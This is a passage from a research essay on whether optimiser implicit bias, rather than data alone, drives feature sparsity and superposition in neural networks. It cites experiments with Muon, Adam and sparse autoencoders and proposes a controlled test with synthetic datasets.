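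This is the best evidence here that we can draw conclusions about features from the implicit bias. It also fits the theory, in which gradient descent learns the strongest components first and adds others only if needed. Simon and colleagues describe a similar pattern in nonlinear networks, where groups of neurons specialise in different features of the data during rich training.

The components that low-rank gradient descent learns one at a time are the directions of greatest variance, which match the factors that generated the data only in special cases, for example when the factors are uncorrelated, at right angles and of different strengths. Suppose a two-layer linear network has to reproduce two factors with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2. The strongest component is their sum, in the direction (1, 1)/√2, with a variance of 1.2. The second is their difference, with a variance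 of 0.8. A network that had learned only the first component could not tell the two factors apart. Once it had learned both, an input containing just one factor would activate both components equally.

The bias can also favour a different feature from the one we want. In another experiment in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, each picture of a handwritten digit had one bright pixel whose position also indicated the correct label. When the pixel and the digit disagreed, networks trained by stochastic gradient descent mostly followed the digit, and those trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. But making the pixel brighter reversed which optimiser did better on digits without the pixel. The preferred feature therefore depended on the data and the optimiser together.

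### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could run the test proposed in the first section by training the same transformer many times, changing only the optimiser or the size of the initial weights. In models with normalisation layers, they could shrink the network's output instead of its initial weights, which Simon and colleagues describe as another way to promote feature learning. All runs would leave out weight decay and end at the same loss.

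It would also help to use two artificial datasets, one built from a few reusable factors per example and the other without sparse factors. The explanations then make different predictions about dictionary sparsity, meaning how few directions an autoencoder needs to explain a given share of the variance:

| Explanation | Data with sparse factors | Data without sparse factors |
|---|---|---|
| The data alone | Sparse, whatever the initial scale | Not sparse, whatever the initial scale |
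| The bias alone | Sparser with a smaller initial scale | Sparser with a smaller initial scale |
| The bias acts on factors in the data | Sparser with a smaller initial scale | No effect of initial scale |

Parts of this experiment have already been done. Ruan and colleagues trained language models of up to 354 million parameters with Adam and Muon, using the same data and training budget. They measured rank, robustness and transfer to new tasks, but not dictionary sparsity. Jacobs and Montúfar did not measure it either in their experiments with mirror maps. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that researchers should design optimisers to favour particular kinds of solution, and gives an example that leads to sparser solutions.

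Researchers should train several autoencoders on each network, with different random starts, and compare the spaces that groups of features span as well as single features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that many individual features change from one autoencoder to the next, although the low-dimensional spaces they span often reappear. Researchers should also train autoencoders on an untrained copy of each network to see how much sparsity comes from the inputs alone.

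Training would also have to last long enough. When Bal gave the toy model 20 features and 20 dimensions, with each feature absent from 99% of inputs, about 82% of the features still shared dimensions after 1,500 steps, but none did after 8,000. An optimiser that was merely slower could therefore seem biased toward superposition.
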